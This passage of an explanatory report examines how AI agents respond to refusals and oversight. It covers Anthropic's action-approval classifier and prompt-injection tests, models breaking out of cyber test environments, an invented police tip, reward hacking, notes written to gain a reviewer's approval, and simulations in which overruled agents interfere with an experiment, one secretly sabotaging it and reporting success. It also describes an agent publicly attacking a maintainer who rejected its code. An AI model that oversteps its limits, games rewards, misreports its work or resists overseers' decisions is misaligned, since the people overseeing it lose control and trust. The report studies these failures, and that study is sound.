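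Hiding even the user's messages made the classifier miss fewer dangerous actions, but also made it block actions the user had plainly requested. An approver needs some information to judge whether the user consented, and the agent has less influence over the user's words than over its own. Anthropic designed the newer classifier never to approve a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a better argument from the agent would not get them approved.

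OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review. Against Anthropic's newest models, they succeeded 0.09% of the time without an automatic approver and never with one. The OpenAI figures are better evidence that an automatic approver helps, because so few attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models without one. But the attacks came from outsiders, and the test didn't measure what an agent does after a refusal.

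### What happens after a block

When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

This limit matters because an imperfect approver will eventually miss something if the agent keeps trying. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and attempts are independent. An agent that makes three attempts will get at least one through 43% of the time, and one that makes twenty will do so 98% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, but an agent that learned from each refusal could succeed even more often.

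Anthropic reports that when Claude is refused, it usually finds a safer way or asks the user, and it describes three such cases from its own offices. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to work around the failure by publishing it on a public website, which was more dangerous than the original plan. The classifier blocked the publication, and the user then decided what to do. Anthropic chose these examples to show its product working, so they are not evidence of how often agents respond well.

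*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises a safety report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of its outputs. But most outputs probably meet no restriction. If one in a hundred did, the model could be circumventing up to 1% of the restrictions it met, and the true rate could be higher because the monitoring may have missed some cases.

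In most of the cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it got past limits on one of its own tools and reached data that a website offered only for a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal.

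Another of the October cases differed in that no approver had refused the action and no rule clearly forbade it. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Requiring approval for every form could have stopped the tip if someone had read it before approving it. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

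### Incidents in cybersecurity tests

The most serious cases came from tests of hacking ability in which companies had removed the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). This was a clear case of bypass, because the models got past a working barrier.

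Anthropic then searched its own records and by September had found four incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations. The barrier was missing in these cases because someone had misconfigured the test environment and left internet access open, although the models had been told they had none. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. In a separate UK government test with internet access deliberately switched on, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

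The incident that worried Anthropic most also involved Mythos 5, which published harmful code that 15 outside computers installed, then used what it learned from one of them to enter a company's database. The model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of real systems. The model in the incident had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and calls the willingness to cause harm for the sake of the task recklessness.

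Nobody refused Mythos 5 anything during the incident, but Anthropic later tested what a refusal might have done. It replayed parts of the record with an added user message reminding the model to leave alone any system that the task didn't name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% of the time when one turn had passed since the reminder, and 40% of the time after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The model could still follow the instruction, but it often disregarded it after a little more work of its own.

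In another incident, an internal research model's assigned target had shut down, which made the task impossible, and the model went on to attack unrelated systems. In replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then always gave up within four turns of finding that the target was down. In replays of a later stage, when the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Both experiments suggest that a refusal works better if it comes before the agent has committed to a plan, though each involved replays of one incident.

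The Mythos 5 incident also shows how an agent can influence an approver, apparently without trying to. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated and the actions as harmless. The Claude Code classifier, which doesn't read the agent's reasoning, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

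Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide their actions. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its operators would not read the answer, compared with 13% otherwise. An approver who asks the agent whether an action is safe may therefore get a less candid answer than the agent could give.

### Reward hacking as a cause

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to reward hacking during training. Some training tasks can be cheated, and others are impossible to complete without cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task of the second kind. In eight it stops and scores 0, and in two it breaks a rule and scores 10. The average is 2, so a training method that compares each attempt with the group's average makes rule-breaking more likely and stopping less likely.

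Anthropic tested the explanation by training a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

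This is good evidence that a lot of reward hacking during training can teach a model to bypass people and their checks. It doesn't show how much the smaller amount in ordinary training contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic separately looked for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning records but did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards were probably not directly teaching the model to reason this way.

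An earlier episode more closely resembles influencing the approver. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had apparently picked up in environments that did. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults, including tasks that models could cheat on.

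Newer models behave better, but not well enough to rely on. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These two models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is hard to apply to real systems. Training that directly targets good behaviour also reduced biased reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

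### Agents that people overrule

Data on how other companies' models respond to a refusal are scarce. The nearest equivalent is a set of simulations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). In one, an agent working for an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project leader had overruled it, and the experiment was about to run. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models and counted how often the agent still interfered with the experiment.

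| Model | Interfered secretly | Interfered openly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

The agents interfered in about 40% of the runs. Most told the team what they had done, such as putting the experiment on hold, which gave people a chance to reverse it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the team would notice if it cancelled the job and would restart it, so it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked specific questions about what had run.

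These rates don't rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly only slightly more often in those runs, but a model that suspects a test may not act as it would in real use. The scenario also gave the agents an ethical reason to resist, which an agent refused permission to repair a database would not have.

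Lynch and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory. An autonomous agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. The veto had kept the code out, so the agent tried to influence the person who held it. A single case can't show how common this behavior is, or whether training had rewarded anything like it.

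### Written rules about refusal

Some companies have written down how a model should behave when people overrule it. Anthropic's rules for Claude, as Lynch and colleagues quote them, forbid secretly sabotaging assigned work and deceiving or manipulating the people in charge. OpenAI has also published a specification, but Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini when Lynch and colleagues wrote their paper.

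Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 is more explicit about refusals. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. An agent that openly put the overruled experiment on hold would not have deceived anyone, but it would have broken Microsoft's rule by overriding a decision people had already made.

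Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence yet of whether the rule works. It plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rule may conflict with the rewards if a model scores nothing for an honest failure, as in the impossible task above. The research model gave up when it could do so without penalty, which suggests that the rule would work better if training did not punish failure. Giving some points for stopping might not be enough. If an honest failure scored 5 points in the impossible task, the average would rise to 6, but the two attempts that broke the rule would still score above it.

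The wording and timing of a rule probably also matter. After the incidents, Anthropic advised its testing partners to give instructions, such as telling a model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. An instruction still applies if the barrier fails, whereas a model wrongly told that it has no access has to explain any access it finds. The replays also suggest that a reminder attached to each refusal, like the one from the Claude Code classifier, would have more effect than a rule the agent read hours earlier.

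### Do refusals return to training?

Developers rarely disclose whether a refusal in everyday use affects later training, but a few uses are public. Anthropic tests its classifier partly on actions that its own employees refused, so those refusals help improve the classifier. Its comparison of harm under the two kinds of approval used sessions from customers who had agreed to let it train on their data. Such sessions could therefore enter training, though an approval would not necessarily count as a reward.

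Anthropic has also added a blocking classifier to some of its reinforcement learning environments. Because this training could teach a model to avoid detection, the company modified the classifier so that training would not reward evasion. One way to do this would be to leave blocked attempts out of the data, though that would introduce the bias described earlier. The precaution at least shows that a developer takes the incentive to evade seriously when a gate operates during training.

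Suppose developers did reward agents with 1 point for each user approval, and users behaved like the testers behind the vigilance figures. A dangerous command would earn 0.83 points on average early in a session and 0.95 after 50 prompts, while a safe one would earn close to 1 throughout. The reward would do little to discourage dangerous commands, especially when the user was tired. An agent that wanted a particular dangerous command approved could improve its chances by waiting until later in the session, or by making dozens of harmless requests first. There is no evidence that any deployed agent has learned to do this.

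The classifier would give a stronger signal because it approved only 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment and was not subject to fatigue. But an agent trained against it could make millions of attempts and might find dangerous commands that it approves, much as the Atari agent found a way of dying that its learned approver didn't detect.
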